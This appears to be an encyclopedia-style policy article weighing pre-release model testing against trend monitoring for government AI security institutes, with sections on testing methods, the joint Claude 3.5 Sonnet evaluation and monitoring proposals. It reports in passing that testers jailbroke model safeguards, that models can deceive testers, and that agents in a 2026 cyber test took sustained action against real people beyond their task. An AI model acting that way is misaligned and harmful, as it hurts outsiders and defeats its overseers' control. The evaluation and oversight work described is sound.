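# Model testing versus trend monitoring as priorities for AI security institutes

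## What AI security institutes do and the choice they face

An AI security institute is a government body that studies what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and what risks they pose. Some have "safety" in their names, others "security" or "standards", and several have changed names. Their staff examine private companies' AI models and report their findings to ministers, officials and often the companies. The United Kingdom opened the first institute in November 2023, the United States announced its own at about the same time, and an international network now has ten members.

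Each institute has to divide its people and money between testing individual models, ideally before their public release, and tracking where AI as a whole is heading. Tracking covers how much computing power developers use, how quickly their methods improve, and who uses the results and for what. Officials and researchers disagree about which should come first, testing or tracking.

### How the institutes began

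The British institute grew out of surprise at the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In April 2023 the government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available when they appear. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became the Taskforce's chair, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Less than a year later the team had more than 30.

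The government gave several reasons for doing this work itself. Companies ran most evaluations of the leading systems they had built, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some questions, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, require secret knowledge that only governments have. Ministers also doubted that they could write good rules for a technology they did not understand.

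In November 2023 the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to Hogarth's report, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there and agreed to an international review of the science of AI risk. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, also agreed to work together on safety evaluations. The Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute). The United States used the summit to announce its own counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to NIST (2023), the institute was part of the US response to an executive order that President Biden had recently issued. It has remained part of NIST ever since.

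A year later, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of poorer countries as joint priorities. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a response to the pace of AI development. The network's first joint guidance followed in 2026 and is summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*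 (2026). It covers how to set the aim of a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's abilities and keep good logs. All of this is advice on testing, and the network has produced no equivalent guide to measuring trends.

### What the UK government asked AISI to do

The founding paper gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It listed three functions: developing and running evaluations of advanced systems, driving basic research on AI safety, and improving the flow of information between government, companies, researchers and the public.

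The plans for evaluations were the firmest. The institute would examine capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of developers' safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. The government made clear from the start that AISI would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Officials accepted that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do, but still expected them to act as an "early warning system" for some of the worst risks.

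Much of the research also supported the tests. One of its three strands was the science of evaluation, including the problem of evaluators underestimating a system. The other two were tools for governing AI and new approaches to making it safer.

AISI's work on understanding AI more widely fell mostly under its third function. It would give current information about frontier AI to the government's Central AI Risk Function, which tracks AI risks for ministers. It would also run the secretariat of an international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that was to summarise existing research. Other ideas, such as collecting data on how people use AI or giving the public a way to report harms, were only possibilities. The functions also overlapped somewhat, since officials expected to study social effects partly through usage data and incident reports after release.

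None of the three functions included measuring the industry's computing power or forecasting when a capability would arrive. The paper discussed computing power only as something AISI needed for its own work. The government had set a goal that required foresight but hired chiefly testers to meet it. That was defensible in 2023, when hardly anyone outside the companies could test a leading model, but it left unclear how tests would prevent surprise about models that did not yet exist.

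The balance today is similar. On its website, the AI Security Institute lists pre-release testing of leading systems first among its activities, followed by informing policymakers about emerging capabilities and risks. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists "state awareness", meaning that decision-makers know how things stand at the frontier, as one of three ways its research is meant to have an effect. It mentions horizon scanning once, as a way to choose which risks to study.

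### Testing and foresight

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK government defined its evaluations as assessments that improve understanding and set no conditions for release. Software may run and mark a set of tasks automatically, or a team of specialists may spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model.

A model may fail a task when given a plain prompt but complete it with better instructions, software tools or more time. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's full ability. AISI found that its quick automated cyber tests often failed to show the most a model could do, so it added probing by joint teams of cyber and AI experts. Evaluators cannot be certain they have found a model's full ability, so a test result is usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

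In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. AISI has no power to block a release, and by May 2024 it had tested one frontier model before deployment, under the voluntary agreement from Bletchley. Timing matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Once such a model is released, though, an institute can test it without asking permission. The US centre, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

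Trend monitoring is the regular measurement of AI development as a whole, including computing power, methods, capabilities and use. Health agencies similarly count flu cases every week, because they can learn little from one patient about whether an epidemic is growing or how fast. Analysts often express growth as a doubling time. If the longest software task that models can complete goes from one hour to two in six months, the doubling time is six months.

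Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that policy may later have to deal with. A farmer does this by reading about a crop disease two countries away, before there are any cases in the field to count. Forecasting estimates how likely an event is by a given time, as when a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Foresight covers monitoring, scanning and forecasting. The three depend on one another, since forecasters need measurements to extrapolate from and an unusual finding from scanning may be worth monitoring regularly.

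This kind of monitoring centers on compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, which analysts count in chips or in operations (single sums or multiplications). Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a year later a better method reaches the same performance with a third as many. Algorithmic progress over that year was threefold. If the developer has also doubled its stock of chips, it can now train a model as though it had six times the original compute. An analyst who counted only chips would see only the doubling. Better methods also let smaller developers build capabilities that once took one of the richest companies in the world, and institutes may not have arranged to test those developers' models.

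### New names and remits

Governments have since changed what they want from the institutes. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the new British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better fitted a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, working with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse. According to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, the institute would no longer focus on bias and free speech, although Kyle said that its work "won't change". The change narrowed the range of risks but left the method largely the same. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, criticised that method, warning that superficial checks could pass systems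 that were not ready, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

The American remit changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its tasks, set out in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also include assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems and the state of international competition in AI, which cannot be done by testing a single model. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed tracking the contest with China among the centre's five focus areas. The US centre therefore has an explicit monitoring task of a kind absent from AISI's founding functions, though the task concerns rivalry between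 states more than the dangers of the technology.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the order gave the new term the same legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Within two weeks, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

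CAISSI's chain of command has changed more than its remit. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had begun reporting informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At that point the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, but it has continued to issue guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

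### The choice

No institute can do everything in these remits. AISI, which calls itself the largest government team in its field, has £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has $10 million. Skilled evaluators are scarce, large tests use a great deal of compute, and access to unreleased models depends on developers' consent, which became disputed in the UK in 2026. Ministers' time is also limited, and a briefing on last week's model uses time that could have gone to discussing the next three years.

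France's institute, INESIA, has advised the network to begin with the decision that the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. INESIA was writing about how to choose among tests, but testing and monitoring also differ in the decisions they inform. In the case of cyber-attacks, a test can establish whether a particular model, with its safeguards in place, will help an unskilled person break into a company's network. The developer can respond at once by repairing the safeguards or delaying release. A minister deciding how many security specialists the country should train needs to know when such help will be cheap and widely available from any supplier. Measurements of capability and cost over time help answer that question, but they are of almost no use to a developer with a release date next month.

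Hogarth acknowledged part of this in 2024. He wrote that many risks come from the setting in which people use a model rather than from the model itself, so governments must also ask whether society is resilient. AISI started a programme on that question alongside its tests.

Advocates of prioritizing testing argue that an institute's few specialists should examine each frontier model directly, because only that can show what a particular model does while its developer still has time to act. Advocates of prioritizing trend monitoring, an idea that dates to a 2021 proposal, before the institutes existed, argue that governments need more warning than a test of one model can give. Others would run the same tests on successive models, so that each result describes one model and also helps track the trend.

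## The case for putting model testing first

Advocates of testing want governments to base their debates about AI on measurements. In their November 2024 review, *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, argued that the response to fears that models could help with cyber-attacks, resist human control or manipulate whole populations should be "let's measure that risk". AISI had evaluated 16 models by then. Ilott and Leung wanted to give ministers "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", though they did not expect the results to settle what ministers should do.

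American supporters made a similar case in early 2025, after a memo from the new Trump administration suggested that agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff, a group that included almost everyone at the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued for saving the institute and responded to critics who called catastrophic AI risk science fiction. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Anthropic had reported that its next model might need stricter safeguards. The newsletter pointed out that critics who dismissed the danger were implying that both companies were wrong or lying. It acknowledged that the critics might be right, but argued that the government needed its own experts to find out.

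### How a pre-deployment test works

UK AISI set out its testing method in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Evaluators first look for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general ability, and often have to judge this before using them. One guide is training compute, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. AISI acknowledged that this rule could miss a dangerous model. The rule comes from research on trends, so even an institute that puts testing first needs some monitoring to decide what to test.

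AISI and the developer then agree on access. Developers usually train the public version of a model to refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. AISI therefore asks for a version trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to fine-tune the model (give it extra training). It also wants regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. To protect its own secrets, AISI seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the tests. Its staff use code names for each company and each exercise, and only people on a named list can see the material.

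Evaluators also need a threat model, an account of how a particular attacker could use AI to cause a particular harm. If the attacker is inexperienced, evaluators write prompts as a beginner would, or take them from recordings of beginners using AI. They try to cover the whole route to the harm, since AISI has found that a model can do badly in one area of cyber security and much better in another. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, specialists choose harmless substitute tasks and check that success on them is good evidence of the real ability. AISI writes its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before it receives the model, which saves time when a release is close.

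Question sets are the quickest tests. Evaluators ask the model hundreds of questions, and a second AI system marks the open-ended answers using guides written by experts. Human experts also mark a sample to check the automatic marker. These tests cover many topics with few resources, but they do not reflect how people use AI, and AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

Agent tasks are closer to real work. Evaluators give the model a goal and a set of software tools, and let it take many steps without help. In cyber security, AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a flag hidden in a target computer system. Software can score the attempt because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

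Specialists then test the model themselves. They may take it through the steps of a defined crime, or start from a broad aim such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. These sessions reveal details that a score leaves out, but they are expensive, and AISI usually runs each scenario only once. In uplift studies, which cost even more, researchers give novices or computer science students a safe version of a worrying task, let some of them use the AI system, and compare the groups, much as in a drug trial.

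A model's test score means little without a comparison, so AISI also gives its tasks to people, choosing experts or novices according to the threat model, and regularly runs its automated tests on publicly available systems. The conditions of the human tests matter, because a person with internet access, plenty of time and a reason to try hard will set a higher baseline than someone without them.

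To test safeguards, evaluators look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the protected version of a model to answer requests it should refuse. They also need to test the model's capabilities, because a very capable model with fairly good safeguards may pose more risk than one with weak safeguards and little dangerous knowledge.

Elicitation affects all the capability tests, and it can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Evaluators keep practice tasks separate from scored ones, because tuning a model on the test itself would exaggerate its ability. Elicitation can also fall short, and AISI said that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a determined attacker would get out of a model.

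Release dates limit how much testing institutes can do. In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If they suggested a worrying improvement on earlier models, staff spent another week or two on manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert probing. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of work by full expert teams, perhaps with an uplift study. AISI did not yet know how well results in one tier predicted results in the next. If the automated tests missed a worrying improvement, the later tiers might never take place.

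AISI aims to report its test results to the developer before release, while the company can still change the model or its safeguards. It also shares them with government. On cyber risks, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for British businesses. The public sees less, because the findings often contain material that could help an attacker.

### The joint tests of late 2024

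In November 2024, the UK and US institutes published their first joint test of this kind, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. According to US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, staff from both institutes tested the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before its public release. They ran separate tests in biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and safeguards, and compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

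| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber security challenges, share solved | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" level tasks within a set of 47 cyber challenges, share solved | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that humans achieved | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks, success rate | UK | 66% | 64% |
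| General reasoning tasks, success rate | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are small. In the American cyber test, the new model and the best of the others were one challenge apart, with scores of 32.5% and 35% on 40 challenges. The institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error, and called their findings preliminary. The results suggest that the new model was somewhat better than the other models at general reasoning and at improving AI systems, and about as good at hacking.

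On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, the model did about as well as the other models and in most cases well below human experts. When US AISI gave it specialist biology software, its performance rose, at times above the experts' level. An official who had seen only the first result would have been much less concerned. Advocates of testing can fairly argue that no measure of compute or investment would have revealed this improvement.

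US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The UK team added jailbreaks of its own and routinely defeated the safeguards too. The published summary does not mention any changes Anthropic made as a result. It stresses that a company may have other defences, so safeguard tests alone cannot show how risky a model is.

US AISI also issued a long technical report (US AISI, 2024). Its appendices describe how staff developed the automatic judge for the safeguard tests and what instructions they gave it, so other researchers could examine the method as well as the scores. The UK institute published none of its biology findings.

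In December 2024 the two institutes published their second joint pre-deployment evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI. They had used an early version of o1 as a comparison model in the Sonnet test. The institutes had now tested models from two competing developers before release.

### GPT-5.5 and the cyber tests of 2026

In 2024, the upgraded Sonnet solved roughly a third of the apprentice-level cyber tasks. About 18 months later, in spring 2026, AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. These simulations require a model to carry out a long sequence of attack steps in a purpose-built network, whereas many of the 2024 challenges tested a single skill.

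GPT-5.5 also exceeded UK AISI's estimates of how fast models were improving. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which means growing about 2.8 times in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growing nearly 6 times in a year. It reported that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested shortly before it, both substantially exceeded even the faster rate. The institute could not say whether this was the start of a new trend.

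This gives advocates of testing a strong argument. A forecaster who relied on the February estimate would have expected weaker models than the ones that arrived, and AISI discovered their actual strength by running them. But AISI could tell the results were surprising only because it had measured earlier models in the same way.

### What government testers can add

Companies test their own models, but advocates argue that the state should test them too. They cite the secret knowledge that the government pointed to when it founded AISI, as well as AISI's independence, since it has no product to sell and can choose which risks to examine.

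The most ambitious version of the security argument is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published in mid-2025 by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. The paper, by an AI policy fellow, proposed turning the US centre, then called CAISI, into a much larger "CAISI+". Some tests would draw on nuclear weapons design information. Others would require the centre to hold a copy of a model's trained parameters, or weights, which hostile states would want to steal. The centre would therefore need a computing facility secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services. The facility could be fairly small, at 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

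FAS estimated that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, at least six times CAISI's budget. The centre's planned staff of 80 to 150 technical specialists would mostly evaluate models, do research and test security. Its director would warn the president directly of severe AI threats, and those warnings would rest partly on what the staff had found in the models.

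Outsiders cannot easily judge how much secret knowledge improves the tests. In the Sonnet exercise, the most relevant British results were the unpublished ones on biology. Withholding them was a reasonable precaution, but the public record therefore contains the argument for special government expertise and little evidence of what the government's experts found.

In March 2026 a British minister told Parliament, without giving a figure, that AISI had identified "a large number" of model vulnerabilities, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government had already said in 2025 that the institute was helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems came into wide use (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025).

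Exact counts of flaws are harder to find. The 2025–26 annual report of AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), credits the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, but its summary of AISI's year gives no number of flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cited that report for their claim that AISI's pre-deployment tests found "dozens of vulnerabilities". AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), had used the same phrase more narrowly in *Our 2025 year in review*, for vulnerabilities found in biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic. These included new universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

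Beaumont also mentioned 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with a security company that attacked AI agents, but this much larger figure measures something different. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, so about one in 29 succeeded. Many of the successes probably exploited the same weaknesses, so 62,000 is best read as a count of successful attacks.

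The argument that testing gets flaws fixed before release therefore rests on a few dozen findings and on ministers' assurances that companies acted on them. Nobody has published how serious the flaws were, how many the companies fixed, or how many they would have found on their own. Fixes also have limits, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

Advocates also argue that an institute has to run tests to learn how to run them. AISI's engineers have described much of the supporting work as "invisible, rarely documented", and said that each new team builds it from scratch. Researchers need safe places to run untrusted code, records of every call to a model, and enough compute to host the largest open-weight systems. AISI has tried to save others this work by publishing its software and, in June 2026, a guide to its methods. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation,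 replaced its own software with AISI's after a three-month trial, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The guide weakens the argument a little, because a new institute can now learn some of what it needs by reading, where AISI had to learn by doing.

Experience of testing still matters because it can teach testers things about AI agents that they might not learn from published data. An accident in 2026 showed this, though it also exposed outsiders to harm. During a cyber test, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, far outside their task. UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating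 dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The newsletter writer who defended US AISI saw a wider use for these skills. A hospital that wants AI to update patient records needs to know how reliably a product does this, but regulators often tell it only to be careful. A government centre could publish tools and guidelines that help others build tests for particular industries. Businesses could then buy with more confidence, and regulators could base rules on measurable performance.

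Testing also gives institutes influence with developers, who have a reason to talk to people who can find faults in their products. UK AISI reports that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development methods and let it support their safety decisions. In July 2026, it described tests of the internal systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. An analyst who worked only from public data would have less to offer in exchange for such access. There is no public record of how often AISI's advice has changed a company's decision.

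### The stamp-of-approval objection

Critics fear that government tests will reassure people more than they should. A company can announce that a state institute examined its model, release it whatever the result, and leave customers to assume that it passed. Developers do mention the tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which accompanied the upgraded Sonnet, lists the joint government testing among the company's work with outside experts and as part of its commitment to responsible development.

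AISI replies, as the government did at its founding, that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'", in Ilott and Leung's words. In its account of its methods, AISI called the science too young for certification and described an evaluation as a snapshot that helps check companies' claims and improve their safeguards. The American newsletter writer went further and counted the lack of regulatory power as an advantage, because it removed most worries about a new government body interfering with the industry.

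This reply deals with what the institutes claim, but the policy writer Anton Leicht was more concerned with how people react to repeated warnings. He supports evaluations as a basis for policy, but argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that each alarming result followed by an ordinary release makes the next result easier to ignore. At the time, no jurisdiction required a model to pass particular tests before release, and evaluators rarely recommended whether a company should go ahead.

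Leicht saw two ways to read this. If the results show serious present danger, evaluators should be publicly calling for companies to stop. If they mainly show where the technology is heading, as Leicht believed, the releases are acceptable and the dramatic reporting is overblown. Either way, evaluators lose credibility, because opponents of regulation can later point to a model that caused alarm, was released anyway and did no harm.

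Journalists' interest in frightening findings makes this worse, and developers can benefit from such findings too, since a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. When a model deceives its testers after a prompt that encourages deception, people who were already worried see proof of danger, while sceptics see a model doing what the testers set it up to do. Leicht wanted more tests of what models tend to do unprompted, and clearer explanations of how much extra harm a model's help would cause.

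The Sonnet test fits Leicht's description fairly well. Two governments got past the model's safeguards, told the developer, and published the finding four weeks after release without making a recommendation. They may have been right that the model posed little danger, but readers had to judge that for themselves.

Leicht proposed that evaluations end in a clear recommendation, on a scale from unrestricted release to no release. Someone other than the testers could make it. Evaluators would also state whether a result mattered for the model tested or for progress towards later ones. AISI could easily adopt this second change, and ministers would then know when a test result is evidence about a trend. Adding recommendations would be harder, because a published recommendation against release would put pressure on the company, and AISI depends on companies to hand over their next models voluntarily.

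## The case for putting trend monitoring first

Pre-deployment testing starts when a developer has a nearly finished model and a release date. Advocates of monitoring think governments need to start preparing much earlier, because training security specialists, protecting power grids or passing a law takes far longer than the few weeks before a release.

### The 2021 proposal

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark urged governments to track AI as they already tracked inflation, road traffic and the spread of COVID-19. The first institute opened more than two years later.

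Whittlestone and Clark argued that new uses of AI, such as facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos), kept surprising governments even though researchers had been developing the underlying technology for more than a decade. They thought officials' usual response, calling together a group of experts, was too slow and haphazard.

They wanted officials to repeat each measurement over time and compare one trend with another. If AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, for instance, a government could put more money into defence.

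Some of this monitoring would cover systems already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and others worked less reliably for some genders and skin types, and IBM then improved its product. A year later, NIST examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences of the same kind. These audits were occasional, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously.

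Monitoring in this sense includes testing, but only of products on the market. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to have the same access as ordinary customers and did not ask for access to companies' secrets. An institute that followed their plan would not need developers' consent, but it would examine each model only after release.

For the rest of the monitoring, officials would track which fields of AI research attracted the most attention, how quickly scores on standard tests rose, and how much data, money and compute went into new systems. The case for early warning depends mostly on tracking data, money and compute. By 2021 researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. Researchers can use them to estimate roughly how well a larger model will perform before anyone trains it, so a government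 that knows who is using large amounts of compute also has some idea who will soon have the most capable systems. Scaling laws are a much weaker guide to when a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, will appear.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central work themselves. Outside researchers could do parts of it, but officials would set the questions and keep the main datasets. This would tie the work to policy and build a staff who understood the technology. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as tracking the use of AI for particular jobs, recording cases of harm, or estimating each company's share of computing resources and skilled researchers.

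They expected several benefits, including better-aimed research funding, clearer standards and pressure on companies whose products ranked badly. They also predicted that if governments ignored the proposal, companies would know more and more that officials did not, new products would take policymakers by surprise, and lawmaking would be hurried. The British government's reaction to ChatGPT the next year fits their prediction of surprise well. Even so, the proposal is of limited help to an institute with a small budget, because it covers fairness, jobs, national competitiveness and security without ranking them.

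### Company reports and data on use

Whittlestone and Clark could assume that developers would publish a good deal about their models. By 2023 developers were publishing less. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's training compute, size or data, citing competition and safety. Monitoring advocates therefore began asking companies for information directly.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the British government could follow the technology, researchers at this independent institute returned to the comparison with inflation. Statisticians reduce thousands of prices to one figure that ministers and the public can use, and the institute wanted something similar for AI. It listed five kinds of information:

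- inputs, such as compute, data and energy
- basic facts about a system, such as its developer, size and cost
- how the developer built and checked it
- its outputs, including the number of users, revenue and recorded accidents
- its side effects on others, such as pollution and loss of privacy

The institute thought published test scores were not enough for this job. A high score may only mean the test questions were in the training data, and companies do not publish their scores consistently. The institute also warned against relying on outside providers, whose commercial interests might affect what they supplied. It suggested pilots that included a public record of harms, government statistics on compute use, and a request that leading developers tell the government when they begin a large training run. Regulators would add what they knew about the industries they oversee.

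*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, sets out in detail what developers might report. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in the week that three leading developers promised the UK government early access to their models. They doubted that this access would be enough. The government, they wrote, "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming", a problem they called the foresight gap.

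One proposal is a voluntary "training run report" for the few new models that used the most compute or had the most general abilities. A developer would state the number of operations in the training run and the number, type and location of the chips. It would also describe its own evaluations and their results. The developer would add to the report as the model progressed, ideally submitting a first version at least a month before training began and another at least a month before release.

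Officials could not get all this information by testing a model. The government would lack the skills to run some of the developer's evaluations, and using a model does not reveal how much compute it took to train. The first report would also arrive before the model existed. Mulani and Whittlestone still wanted officials to have early access to models.

A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme, which makes it far cheaper than a testing programme. However, leaked reports would help competitors or criminals, and a developer might stop looking for dangerous abilities if it feared how the government would use the results. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested tight security and written assurances about that use, possibly including some protection from legal liability.

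Compute figures and the developer's own tests do not show what happens once people start using a model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argued that governments had focused on pre-release information, which cannot fully predict a system's effects. Customers combine models with other tools in ways that testers do not anticipate, and the risk depends on who uses the combined system and for what.

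Some advocates of trend monitoring wanted governments to connect three kinds of data: which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. In recruitment, for example, a model might tend to rate some applicants' CVs lower because of their names. A test could detect the bias, and an incident report might describe one rejected applicant. Only data on use would show that many large employers were screening CVs with the same few systems, so that one applicant could face the same bias almost everywhere.

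Data on AI use are hard to collect. Users expect their conversations to be private, companies do not want competitors to learn which markets are growing, and people can run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company sees the traffic. Stein and colleagues suggested starting with public information, such as published reports of harm, which the UK's Central AI Risk Function could collect and use to check its estimates.

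### What a monitoring unit would track

These proposals suggest a fairly consistent set of measurements. The table gives examples for compute, algorithms and deployment.

| Area | Indicator | Source | Decision it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Chipmakers' revenue, prices and product mix | How much electricity supply to plan for |
| Compute | Size and location of a coming training run | Developers' reports | Which models to prepare to test |
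| Algorithms | Compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability | Test scores combined with training figures | When to lower a compute threshold |
| Algorithms | Use of AI in developers' own research | Developers' disclosures | Whether to plan for faster progress |
| Deployment | Use by industry and type of task | Companies that host models, business surveys | Which sectors need backup systems |
| Deployment | Accidents, misuse and other harm | Incident reports, regulators, polls | Whether safeguards need to change |

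The best-developed public figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles roughly every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was growing about sixfold a year.

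This estimate covers new capacity added worldwide in each quarter, not the total computing power in existence, which would keep rising even if sales stopped growing. Epoch AI derives its Nvidia figures from the company's revenue, the price of each chip and the mix of chips that Nvidia describes to investors. To add different chips together, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts each one into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed in a simple type of arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100 chip.

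Chip sales figures don't show who is using the chips or whether they are training new models or answering customers' questions. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It is also unclear whether growth is still slowing, because the few signs Epoch AI found were not statistically significant and might have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

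Companies' own reports would fill some of these gaps. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. It disclosed the electrical power of its fleet, which rose from about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the same year. Compute more than quadrupled while power tripled because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

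Electricity is also the favourite example of a warning that the American government missed. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a small office following compute trends could have foreseen the power shortage now holding back data centres, and that officials could have started removing regulatory obstacles years sooner. It concludes, "Straight lines on graphs could have told us the future." The right trend is easy to pick in hindsight, but electricity is one of the stronger cases because demand for it follows fairly directly from the number of chips.

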